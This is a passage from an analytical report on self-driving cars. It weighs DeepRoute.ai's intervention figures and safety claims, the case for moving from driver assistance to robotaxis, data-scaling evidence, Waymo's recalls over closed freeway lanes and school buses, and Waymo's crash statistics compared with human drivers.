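Comparing the two distances gives only a rough guide, because many interventions don't prevent anything. A driver who sees the car drifting towards a parked van will grab the wheel before finding out whether the software would have corrected itself. Even if it hadn't, the car might only have scraped a mirror, or another driver might have made room.

The required distance between critical interventions depends heavily on what share of them would have ended in a crash. If all of them would have, the system needs 500,000 km between interventions to match the yardstick. If only one in ten would have, it needs 50,000 km, which is between five and six doublings from 1,000 km. At one in a hundred, it needs 5,000 km, or a little over two doublings. Engineers can estimate the share by replaying each intervention in a simulator and letting the software keep driving,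 but DeepRoute.ai's release contains no such estimate.

Other errors make the system look better than it is. Owners choose when to switch it on, and many will take the wheel before a junction they know it handles badly, which keeps the worst places out of the count. An inattentive driver may fail to intervene when they should, which also raises the average distance between interventions. The company decides which interventions are "critical". MPCI is most useful for tracking one company's progress on similar roads with an unchanged definition, and much less useful for comparing companies or deciding when to remove the driver.

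### Is the system already safer than a human?

When Zhou gave the April figures, he also said that available data showed the safety of current systems to be "several times higher than that of human drivers". He can't have meant the software by itself. It needs a critical intervention every 50 km, so without a human driver it would match the American benchmark only if no more than one in 10,000 of those interventions had prevented a crash. To be three times as safe as a human, it would need that share to be no more than one in 30,000. Hardly anyone would call an intervention critical if it was that unlikely to have prevented a crash.

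The claim makes more sense for a car with both the system and a driver. Suppose the software gets into trouble every 50 km and the driver prevents a crash in all but one of every 30,000 cases. The car then crashes once every 1.5 million km, three times the yardstick distance. The system may deserve part of the credit, because it doesn't get tired and may brake for something the driver has missed. But that crash rate is for the software and driver together, and nobody can work out from it how the software would do without a driver.

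Even as a claim about the pair, it needs more support than the company has offered. According to the release, cars running DeepRoute.ai's "active safety systems" covered 1.3 billion km in 44.8 million hours over the previous year. That averages 29 km/h, so much of the driving was probably in city traffic. The total doesn't measure how far urban NOA drove, since active safety functions such as emergency braking can also work while a person drives. At the American rate, human drivers would have had about 2,600 police-recorded crashes over that distance. The company should therefore have enough data for a proper comparison with people driving similar new cars on similar roads, but the release includes neither a crash count nor a description of the human drivers Zhou had in mind.

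Zhou was more cautious about the future. He expected "truly safe advanced intelligent driving systems" within two to three years, or between April 2028 and April 2029. That timing fits Liu's date, but Zhou did not say the systems would drive without anyone at the wheel.

### What the driver does besides driving

The driver of an assisted car also serves as a backup when hardware fails. If the main computer fails at 60 km/h on an elevated road, an alarm sounds and the driver steers. If the electric brake booster fails, the driver of most cars can still slow down through the hydraulics by pushing the pedal harder. A driverless car has to handle these failures without a driver, while covering about 17 metres every second at that speed.

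A driverless car needs a second computer, with its own power supply and enough working sensors to guide the car to a stop. It also needs a second way to brake and steer. Engineers call this redundancy. The backup doesn't have to be able to finish the trip, but a fault that disables the main system must not disable the backup too.

Some carmakers have started to build redundant hardware into ordinary models. *Auto China 2026 spotlighting AI-driven shift in car industry* (Li, 2026) reports that He Xiaopeng of XPeng described the company's newest car as the first Chinese vehicle with full hardware redundancy to robotaxi standards. Yihang Intelligence made its robotaxi prototype by adding redundancy to a mass-produced car, according to Gasgoo. So a production car can be a sensible starting point, but a software update can't add a second steering motor. DeepRoute.ai's own robotaxi announcement,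 *DeepRoute.ai to Launch Robotaxi Operations Using Consumer-Grade Production Vehicles*, covers software, maps and the cost of conversion but does not mention backup brakes or steering.

After a fault, the car has to select where to stop based on what still works and what is behind it. It might reach the next lay-by, pull over at the kerb or, if it can no longer steer reliably, stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. The technical term for the result is a "minimal risk condition", which is more accurate than "safe stop" because a stationary car on a fast road is itself a hazard.

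Stopping also causes different problems when many cars do it at once. In late March 2026, a system failure hit Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan. Gasgoo reports that several stopped during trips, leaving some passengers stuck inside for long periods. Baidu suspended the service across the city and had not announced a restart by May. Human-driven taxi fleets don't fail this way, because thousands of drivers don't all lose the ability to drive at the same time.

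Remote assistance can handle some of the remaining cases. In 虎嗅网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), Pony.ai says its remote staff may step in when a passenger has an urgent request or when traffic controls disrupt a route. At the end of 2025 in Guangzhou, one assistant looked after about 20 cars, and Pony.ai says its technology now allows 30. This would not be enough for a system with DeepRoute.ai's April MPCI. Thirty robotaxis each driving 300 km a day would need 180 critical interventions a day. Remote staff can make decisions for a car that has time to wait, but they could do little about most of these interventions because they watch a delayed video feed and can't react as quickly as a driver in the car.

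A driverless service also has to handle small jobs other than driving. If a passenger leaves a door open on an ordinary car running without a driver, the operator may have to send someone to shut it. Tesla can remotely close the doors of its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

A product planner at a carmaker told 定焦One that responsibility for a crash at Level 4 "certainly" lies with the maker. The planner thought that much of the main model and data from Levels 2 and 3 would carry over, but that companies would have to add systems private cars had never needed, such as one for handling extreme situations remotely.

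Assigning responsibility also requires better records. Zhu Peitian, technical director of a company that makes data recorders for automated cars, pointed out that a logged command to slow down doesn't prove that the car slowed. Investigators also need wheel speeds and other physical measurements, all recorded on synchronised clocks. DeepRoute.ai supplies software for cars that other companies build, so before it can sell a driverless system, it has to agree with the carmaker, and perhaps a taxi operator, on who pays when the logged commands and the physical measurements disagree.

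### The dispute over the step from Level 2 to Level 4

DeepRoute.ai, Tesla, XPeng and Momenta all expect to move from driver assistance to driverless cars. They argue that the driving task is the same whoever is responsible for it. A car must yield to cyclists at both Level 2 and Level 4, so they think a company can sell assistance now, let customers pay for the hardware, learn from their driving and reduce interventions until the car no longer needs a driver. Yu Qian, chief executive of QCraft, another Chinese supplier, told Gasgoo that its two businesses share one technical architecture and differ only in the form of the product. Momenta uses a single driving model and wants to extend it to vans and trucks.

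Gasgoo's view that this route is proven was premature in May 2026, at least for the Chinese suppliers. Their return to robotaxis is some evidence for the route, since it shows that they believe in it and are willing to spend money on it, but they could still be wrong.

Waymo reached the opposite view after testing a highway driver-assistance system on its own employees, when it was still Google's self-driving project. It dropped the idea after cameras recorded some of them using their phones or dozing. In 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, called it a misconception that a company could keep improving a driver-assistance system until it became driverless. Pony.ai built for driverless service from the start.

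The employees' behaviour suggests that as the software improves, driver inattention becomes a bigger problem before it becomes a smaller one. A driver who has to intervene every 50 km stays fairly alert. A driver who has to intervene every 1,000 km, about once a month for a typical owner, is tempted to stop paying attention but is still essential. A company that develops driver assistance into a driverless system has to put its customers through this stage, while one that starts with trained safety operators on a few streets can keep private owners out of it.

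*Robotaxi on the Road* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study mentioned earlier, reports on 79 test rides, covering 786 km, with four Level 4 robotaxi companies in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Five rides had a safety operator in the car. BCG's testers suspected a takeover in three, meaning that an operator took control or that the car stopped abruptly for no clear reason and stood still for tens of seconds or longer. They also tried leading urban NOA systems, which needed almost no help in simple traffic. In the evening rush hour in central Shenzhen, however, every system needed at least four interventions in a 50-minute trip.

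If the robotaxis averaged 25 km/h, their three suspected takeovers in 786 km amount to about one every ten hours, against almost five an hour for the assisted cars. The conditions differed, because the robotaxis kept to their approved operating areas while the testers chose a hard trip for the assisted cars. Passengers also can't see when a remote assistant helps a robotaxi. These problems probably don't explain the whole difference. The Shenzhen result doesn't contradict DeepRoute.ai's figure, because BCG counted all interventions and DeepRoute.ai counts only critical ones. BCG also does not name the systems it tested.

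BCG names no sponsor for the study and describes it as its own research. In its disclaimer, BCG says it used data and assumptions from other sources without verifying them, and it doesn't say whether any robotaxi company was a source or a client. A consultancy that sells advice to this industry may be inclined to judge its leading companies favorably. Wang and colleagues conclude, for instance, that robotaxis already outperform human drivers in safety. But 786 km is too short a distance to support that conclusion, because an average American driver goes more than 600 times as far between recorded crashes.

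Their more durable argument is that a newcomer from Level 2 needs more than software. It has to learn to dispatch a fleet, handle breakdowns and win permits. It also has to build a safety record, first with operators aboard, then without them, and then in pilot services. BCG thinks this could take years, and in April 2026 it found that even the fastest newcomers were still in early testing.

XPeng has moved faster than that since. It took eight months to go from tests with someone in the driver's seat to tests without, and eleven to go from announcing the business to getting a permit for Level 4 demonstration services, according to 爱范儿's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026). By late November it was giving passengers rides with the driver's seat empty, and it planned a demonstration service in some areas by the end of the year. In May it had been aiming for early 2027. 爱范儿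 attributes the speed to XPeng's use of the same vehicle platform and software base as its assisted cars. The Chinese wording refers only to the driver's seat, so an employee may still be sitting beside it. Getting permission for a demonstration is also much easier than running a large service, which XPeng has yet to show it can do.

Huawei, which also supplies driving systems to Chinese carmakers, takes a third position. AutoTechInsight's *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots* reports that Huawei executive Jin Yuzhi says companies cannot skip Level 3 and expects large-scale Level 3 sales in 2027. Level 3 doesn't remove the attention problem, because a person still has to take over when the alert sounds and may have been watching a film until then. Robotaxi companies have already skipped Level 3, so it can't be strictly necessary, though it may be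 the most likely next step for private cars.

### How Tesla took the driver out

Tesla is the best test of the dispute because it started with supervised software in customers' cars and now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the earlier steps below as they happened. The account of the last step comes from 虎嗅网.

- **October 2020:** Tesla gives a small group of owners software that drives on city streets under their supervision.
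- **November 2022:** It opens the software to everyone in North America who has bought the option.
- **June 2025:** It starts paid rides in part of Austin, Texas, in ordinary Model Y cars. An employee in the front passenger seat can stop the car.
- **December 2025:** It tests cars in Austin with nobody inside.
- **January 2026:** It begins to give some passengers in Austin rides without an employee in the car.
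- **Early September 2026:** It starts paid rides in the Cybercab, again in part of Austin.

Tesla's driverless rides refute the strong version of the barrier argument, that driver assistance can't grow into a driverless system. Tesla started with a production car, kept its cameras and basic approach, and removed the person. Judging whether those rides are safe enough requires the crash records.

The weaker version of the claim holds up fairly well. Tesla took five years and three months to get from its first supervised city driving to its first public rides without an employee in the car. It went through the same stages as a company that had aimed at Level 4 from the beginning, with a limited operating area, staff in the cars, and then a few cars without staff. It first removed the human from cars that it ran itself, where it could choose the streets and send someone out if a car got stuck.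 Doing the same for the cars it had sold to the public was a separate and harder problem.

The Cybercab then faced a regulatory problem that reducing interventions can't solve. American safety standards are written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. On 4 September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has neither. Eleven days later it asked for more evidence, due by 30 September. At the start of September, Tesla had 420 automated vehicles registered in Texas, only 45 of them Cybercabs. Registrations don't show how many of the 420 were running without staff.

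DeepRoute.ai could move faster than Tesla did, since it can copy what worked and Chinese cities already have a procedure for removing safety operators. Tesla took about seven months to go from its first paid rides to some without an employee, and XPeng's eight months of testing are similar. At that speed, DeepRoute.ai could have driverless robotaxis in a few districts during 2027 if its software is as ready as theirs was. That would leave about two years to expand.

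The schedule is tighter for private cars because carmakers usually settle the brakes, steering and electronics of a new model two or three years before it goes on sale. For driverless cars to be in showrooms in large numbers by 2029, DeepRoute.ai's customers would have to order the backup hardware about now, for a system whose progress was still measured in tens of kilometres in April.

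## Will more driving data solve the rare situations?

Liu Xuan proposes to handle rare situations by collecting more data. More driving does uncover more of them, but at a diminishing rate, and a car can still fail in situations it has met many times. In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off American freeways because they kept driving into lanes closed for roadworks.

### How often does something new turn up?

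Suppose engineers sort everything a fleet has met into kinds, such as "mattress in the road" or "police officer waving cars through a red light". They can then estimate how likely the next kilometre is to bring a kind that isn't on their list:

chance of a new kind in the next kilometre ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ kilometres driven

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing devised it for wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because any kilometre in the record could have come last. A kilometre that came last would have been new to the fleet only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record. The share of such kilometres is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the distance in kilometres, and the chance that the next kilometre brings something new should be about the same.

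How fast the chance falls depends on how rare the rare kinds of situation are. In the illustration below, it falls with the square root of the distance driven, as it would if the 10th most common kind turned up 1/100 as often as the most common one, the 100th turned up 1/10,000 as often, and so on. The starting values are invented.

| Distance driven so far | Kinds seen so far | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance of a new kind in the next km |
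|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million km | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 billion km | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Driving a hundred times as much makes a fleet only ten times less likely to meet a kind of situation it hasn't seen before. The list of kinds it has seen keeps growing, but at any point half of them have come up only once, which gives a network little to learn from.

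Cars with DeepRoute.ai's active safety systems covered 1.3 billion km in a year, according to *DeepRoute.ai CEO Maxwell Zhou*. In the illustration, a fleet with that much experience would still meet a new kind of rare situation every 36,000 km. One robotaxi driving 300 km a day would meet one every four months, and the 100,000 vehicles of the fleet reading would together meet more than 800 a day.

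Another tenfold cut would take 130 billion km of driving. If the 600,000 cars that now have the system each drive 10,000 km a year, they will need more than 20 years to cover that distance. To cover it by the end of 2029, the company would need an average of more than four million cars on the road over the three years. It had planned to pass one million cars in 2026.

However, the car won't necessarily crash when it meets a new kind of situation. A network that has learned to steer around a mattress will probably steer around a sofa too. If the software crashed in one of every ten new situations, the illustration would imply one such crash every 360,000 km, somewhat worse than the average American driver, who covers about 500,000 km between police-recorded crashes. If it crashed in one of every hundred, the distance would be 3.6 million km, about seven times that driver's. Going from one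 in ten to one in a hundred would increase the distance between these crashes as much as collecting a hundred times as many kilometres of driving data. So if Liu's date is right, it will probably be more because the model copes well with things it has never seen than because the company has collected so many kilometres.

The estimate also assumes that the next kilometre comes from the same mix of roads as the earlier ones. It would be too optimistic for a service in Riyadh whose system was trained in Shenzhen. And the number of kinds depends on who sorts them, since "furniture in the road" could count as one kind or fifty. A company could test Liu's condition directly by choosing one way of sorting and publishing how the number of kinds seen only once changes with distance. DeepRoute.ai's release gives only the distance and the hours.

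### Experiments with more data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, reports the largest relevant published test of how prediction and planning improve with scale. The test used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, or about 9 million km. The models received the positions of road users, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights over the past five seconds, rather than camera images. They then predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

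The team trained 84 models, from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, with seven different budgets of computing. The prediction error followed this curve, in which *b* is negative:

error = *a* × computing^*b* + floor

For each amount of computing, the team also looked for the combination of model size and data that gave the smallest error. The best model size grew as computing^0.63 and the best number of training examples as computing^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model would be about 4.3 times as large and would train on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents help engineers divide computing between model size and data, but they don't measure how quickly a car becomes safer.

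With the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need more data because so much of it is routine, such as driving straight ahead. This supports Liu's emphasis on data. The small model size fits less well with the 40 billion parameters of DeepRoute.ai's foundation model, although a model that takes in images and reasons in words has to do more than Waymo's did.

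The floor in the formula is the error that would remain no matter how much computing the team added. Some of it may be real unpredictability, because nobody can know which way a pedestrian will turn. The team thinks much of it more likely comes from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified inputs. If the simplified inputs are the cause, an end-to-end model might do better because it loses less information between the sensors and the decision. Otherwise, more driving data of the same kind will eventually stop helping.

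The gains carried over to closed-loop driving. After brief extra training on following a route, the models drove through 30-second simulated scenes in which some of the other road users reacted to them. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, again towards a floor. But the count includes cars that were merely slow as well as those that crashed, and the team warns that it tested too narrow a range of compute budgets to establish the form of the trend. The results therefore don't justify extending the curve to December 2029.

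A model's average error can also fall without the model getting any better at rare situations. Most of the recordings show ordinary driving, so most of the error comes from ordinary driving, and a model can reduce it a good deal by getting slightly better at following the car in front.

Baniodeh and colleagues describe similar evidence for end-to-end models from Zheng and colleagues (2024), who trained such models on 4 million examples from 30,000 hours of driving in 23 types of scenario. Performance followed a power law in the amount of data, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and it rose markedly when long-tail scenarios made up a larger share of the data. Yao and colleagues (2025), however, found that their largest models began to memorise the training data, and they cautioned against scaling past a certain point.

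The choice of data can matter as much as the quantity. In the LEAD experiments, changing only the teacher program raised the score on long routes by half.

### What customers' cars can and can't record

DeepRoute.ai's customers drove for 44.8 million hours in the year to April 2026, a hundred times as long as the recordings in the Waymo study. This is a real advantage, because an event that happens once in ten million kilometres would have happened to them about 130 times, compared with about 11 times in a year for a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis. Private owners also drive in places where no robotaxi company has a permit.

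The cars can also learn from the traffic around them. When Waymo's researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, ten miles of observed driving helped as much as two or three miles driven by the car itself. All the observations came from Waymo's well-equipped cars, so observed miles are probably less useful when a private car with cheaper sensors records them.

No company could keep all the data such a fleet collects. If a car's cameras produced ten gigabytes an hour after compression, 44.8 million hours would produce about 450 million gigabytes. The 1.3 billion km is therefore the distance over which the cars could have detected something interesting. The amount of data used for training is likely to be far smaller, and the company's release doesn't give it.

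The recordings are also what statisticians call censored, because they stop showing what the software would do at the moment when that would be most informative. When a driver brakes for a scooter, the car records a good example of what to do, but not how the software would have handled the situation alone.

Engineers can run the software in shadow mode, where it plans without controlling the car, and compare its plan with what the human driver did. But the plan doesn't affect other traffic. If the software would have edged into a gap and the driver didn't, engineers never learn whether the van behind would have let the car in.

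This is less of a problem for driverless vehicles. Neolix, a Beijing company that runs Level 4 delivery vans, has logged 300 million km, Ang reports, and its vans go into fish markets and building-material markets, which are much less orderly than a traffic lane. That is less than a quarter of the distance DeepRoute.ai's customers covered in a year, but when no human takes over, Neolix sees the outcome of its software's decisions. A small van's mistakes are also easier to tolerate than those of a robotaxi carrying passengers.

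### Selecting near misses and inventing new ones

Almost all driving is uneventful, so companies program their cars to save the moments that might matter. Hard braking, a sudden swerve or a driver grabbing the wheel can each trigger a recording. So can a short time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 15 metres from a stopped van and approaching at 10 metres a second would hit it in 1.5 seconds. A program that saves every case below two seconds would save this one. The program would miss a car that passed a parked bus too fast when nobody stepped out, which is the sort of case DeepRoute.ai's critic is meant to catch.

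Wu Jianping, a transport researcher at Tsinghua University who works on convoys of automated trucks, told National Business Daily in November 2026 that 99.9 percent of ordinary road testing has little value for checking a system. If the same share holds for training, only about 1.3 million of DeepRoute.ai's 1.3 billion km are useful. Engineers still need some of the rest, because a network trained mostly on emergencies may brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags. It needs enough ordinary driving to learn how rare emergencies are.

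Wu's answer is simulation. His team connects a real test vehicle to a virtual world and puts it through one rare situation after another, with only a few runs for ordinary scenes. He says this makes testing tens or even hundreds of times more efficient and cuts years of testing to months. Wu is promoting the method and gave no comparison of crash rates, so the speed-up is in how many hard cases a vehicle can go through in a day.

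Programmers build a conventional simulator by hand, with streets, vehicles and rules for how traffic moves. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next in a scene, given what the car does. Because it learns from recordings, it can start from a real street and then vary it, for example by adding rain or making the scooter come out a second earlier. It can also continue a scene past the moment when the driver intervened, which partly fills the gap in the customers' recordings.

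Simulation is most useful for situations the fleet has met only once or twice. From a single recording of a sofa on a flyover, engineers can produce thousands of versions with different speeds, lighting and traffic. The gain could be large, since half the known kinds of situation in the illustration above had turned up only once. Simulation helps much less with kinds that nobody has met or imagined. If the recordings contain few collisions with sofas, a learned model's prediction of where a sofa will go after being hit is also close to a guess.

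Published measurements are still modest, and in the *Lao Siji* experiments with openpilot most of the gain came early. Pony.ai says its new world model, PonyWorld 2.0, finds weak spots in its driving software and directs data collection towards them. The idea is sensible, and Pony.ai has driverless cars on the road to supply data. But the company's release, *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026), contains no measurements of how much this helps, and outsiders can't yet tell how many rare failures it prevents.

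### Traffic cones

Waymo's difficulties on freeways came from kinds of situations it had already recorded. The recordings in its 2025 scaling study included construction zones, road closures and freeway driving, though Waymo may not train its robotaxis on exactly that collection.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some of the cars had driven past signs saying that the ramp was closed, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Miller (2026) wrote in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that Waymo paused its freeway service and updated the software. A robotaxi recall usually means a software change that the regulator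 monitors, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

By the autumn the cars were back on freeways, and the problem returned. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) listed at least eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo issued another update. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered a coned-off stretch a few days after that update. But *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. If both describe the same incident, it happened before the update and isn't evidence that the update failed.

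California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also mentions a car that tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, the only areas outside California where it had offered it, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

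On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). It was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That counts in its favour, but road workers stand behind the cones that close those lanes, and they have little time to get away from a car moving at freeway speed.

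Waymo could keep its service going by withdrawing from the roads its software couldn't handle. A robotaxi company can do this at any time, and Liu's forecast allows for it if the forecast is about robotaxi fleets. But someone who had bought a driverless car to commute on the freeway could no longer use it for that commute if freeways were ruled out.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for one. The company updated its software in November and filed a recall in December. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient at that point and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

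In a letter now in NHTSA's files, the Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo then tried collecting more data on this situation. The district lent it seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," a district official told School Transportation News. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the total had reached 24 violations by mid-January.

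The violation on 12 January was unusual because a remote agent's mistake caused it. The car stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that six vehicles passed the bus in all. So at least one human driver behind the robotaxi made the same mistake.

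Waymo's driving near school buses seems to have improved eventually. The company said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo also says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, but schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

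NHTSA describes the defect as passing a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The second of Waymo's November recalls sounds similar, as it followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. In both cases the software apparently recognised what it had to stop for and then set off too soon. Engineers would have to add a rule or train the software on examples that show how long to wait, because thousands more pictures of school buses would do little to fix the problem.

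Even if Waymo's account is accurate, the citations continued for about four months after the first fix, although school buses are large, yellow and run on a timetable. Engineers can work on other faults at the same time, so this delay doesn't show how long it would take to handle all the rare situations. But retraining, which DeepRoute.ai says takes 12 hours a round, is only part of the time needed to fix a fault. Engineers also have to understand the fault and then wait long enough to see whether it comes back.

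### Help from the roadside

Liu Zhifeng, an engineer at Dongfeng Motor, a DeepRoute.ai customer, doubts that better software in the car will be enough. Liu, who works on connecting vehicles with roads and data centres, told an industry forum in September 2026 that "individual vehicle intelligence is nearing the long-tail boundary". He expects the next gains to come from roadside equipment and cloud services, according to Gasgoo's *Dongfeng's Liu Zhifeng* (2026).

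There is a good argument for giving cars information from outside their own sensors. A camera on a lamp post can see a delivery rider hidden behind a bus and send the rider's position to the car. More training can't make the car's own cameras see that rider. A cloud service can also warn of a closed lane several kilometres ahead.

Liu Zhifeng's figures are less persuasive. In the city of Shiyan, Dongfeng routinely operates more than 230 vehicles with drivers and 15 unmanned delivery vehicles with such support, which he says raises efficiency by over 20 percent. Higher efficiency doesn't show that the vehicles are safer, and 15 unmanned vehicles are too few to show anything about rare events. He also gave no evidence that in-car software has stopped improving, and the scaling experiments suggest it hasn't.

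Companies that rely on the car itself disagree with him about where the limit lies. James Peng, the chief executive of Pony.ai, had told Tsui (2026) earlier that month, in *Pony.ai’s CEO thinks robotaxis will be widespread within five years*, that "the technology problem is pretty much already solved". A more specific reply is that radio links fail and most roads have no such equipment. A driverless car has to be safe without outside help, so it needs good software even in a city with sensors at every junction.

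Waymo's record gives some support to each side. Road authorities usually know about planned closures in advance, so a reliable live feed might have kept many of its cars out of the construction zones. The feed would have had to be accurate to within a lane and an hour, because crews put cones out late and move them. But the wrong answer from Michigan shows that outside help can also introduce errors.

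The American company Glydways avoids the problem by running small automated cars on its own narrow guideways, where they meet no other traffic, pedestrians or animals. Nick Gibson, its president for Asia-Pacific, told the Macau conference that this also lets it carry far more people than a traffic lane can. A city can take a milder approach by installing roadside sensors, which make some of its streets easier for automated cars. A robotaxi operator can start on those streets, but in 2029 private owners will still mostly be driving on roads without sensors.

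## How safe are the driverless cars already on the road?

On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, though they have also driven into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to show a large reduction in injuries, but not yet in deaths. The evidence for other companies is much weaker. Baidu says its robotaxis are about ten times safer than human drivers but doesn't say how often they crash, and DeepRoute.ai's announcements contain no record of driverless driving.

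### Waymo's crash figures

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that run automated cars in the United States to report their crashes. Waymo combines its reports with its mileage on a public web page. The figures below cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and count all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles (crashes) | Human drivers, per million miles (expected crashes) | Reduction (95% interval) |
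|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (3) | 0.21 (58) | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 (183) | 3.77 (1,024) | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 (80) | 1.61 (437) | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 (13) | 1.06 (286) | 95% (92–98%) |

The rates and reductions come from Waymo, and the crash counts are calculated from them. The intervals come from applying the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, to Waymo's crash counts and treating the human rate as exact.

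The first row is based on only three crashes, and that count could rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the case as "unknown" until the report arrives. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

Waymo's researchers calculated crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where its cars drive. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, they weighted each part of a city by its share of Waymo's driving. They also raised the injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. They made no such correction for crashes that set off airbags or caused serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

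The rates count vehicles in crashes, because a crash between two human drivers is a crash for both of them. Dividing the number of American crashes by the miles driven gives 1.9 per million miles, but the average vehicle is in 3.3 crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

The matching is good but incomplete. Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the figures don't show how safe the cars are in it. The comparison also excludes the freeway driving that Waymo stopped in November.

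Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Their study covered 56.7 million miles up to January of that year and, according to Waymo's summary, found significantly fewer crashes with injuries and with airbag deployments. The results have held up as the fleet has grown. In an earlier update, at 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported a reduction of 92 percent for serious injuries and 82 percent for all injuries. Total crashes can still rise as the fleet grows. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while the number per mile had fallen.

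The biggest drop is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. They do least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes another vehicle has hit the Waymo.

### An independent study

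Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the description of every crash that operators of Level 4 cars reported from July 2021 to December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent of 736 crashes. The rest were mostly bumps and scrapes that human drivers wouldn't have reported.

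In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, or one every 1.3 million km, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The paper is a preprint and its mileage comes from Waymo, but the researchers didn't work for the company. Their method favors human drivers because they counted every "maybe" as a crash and didn't adjust for unreported human crashes.

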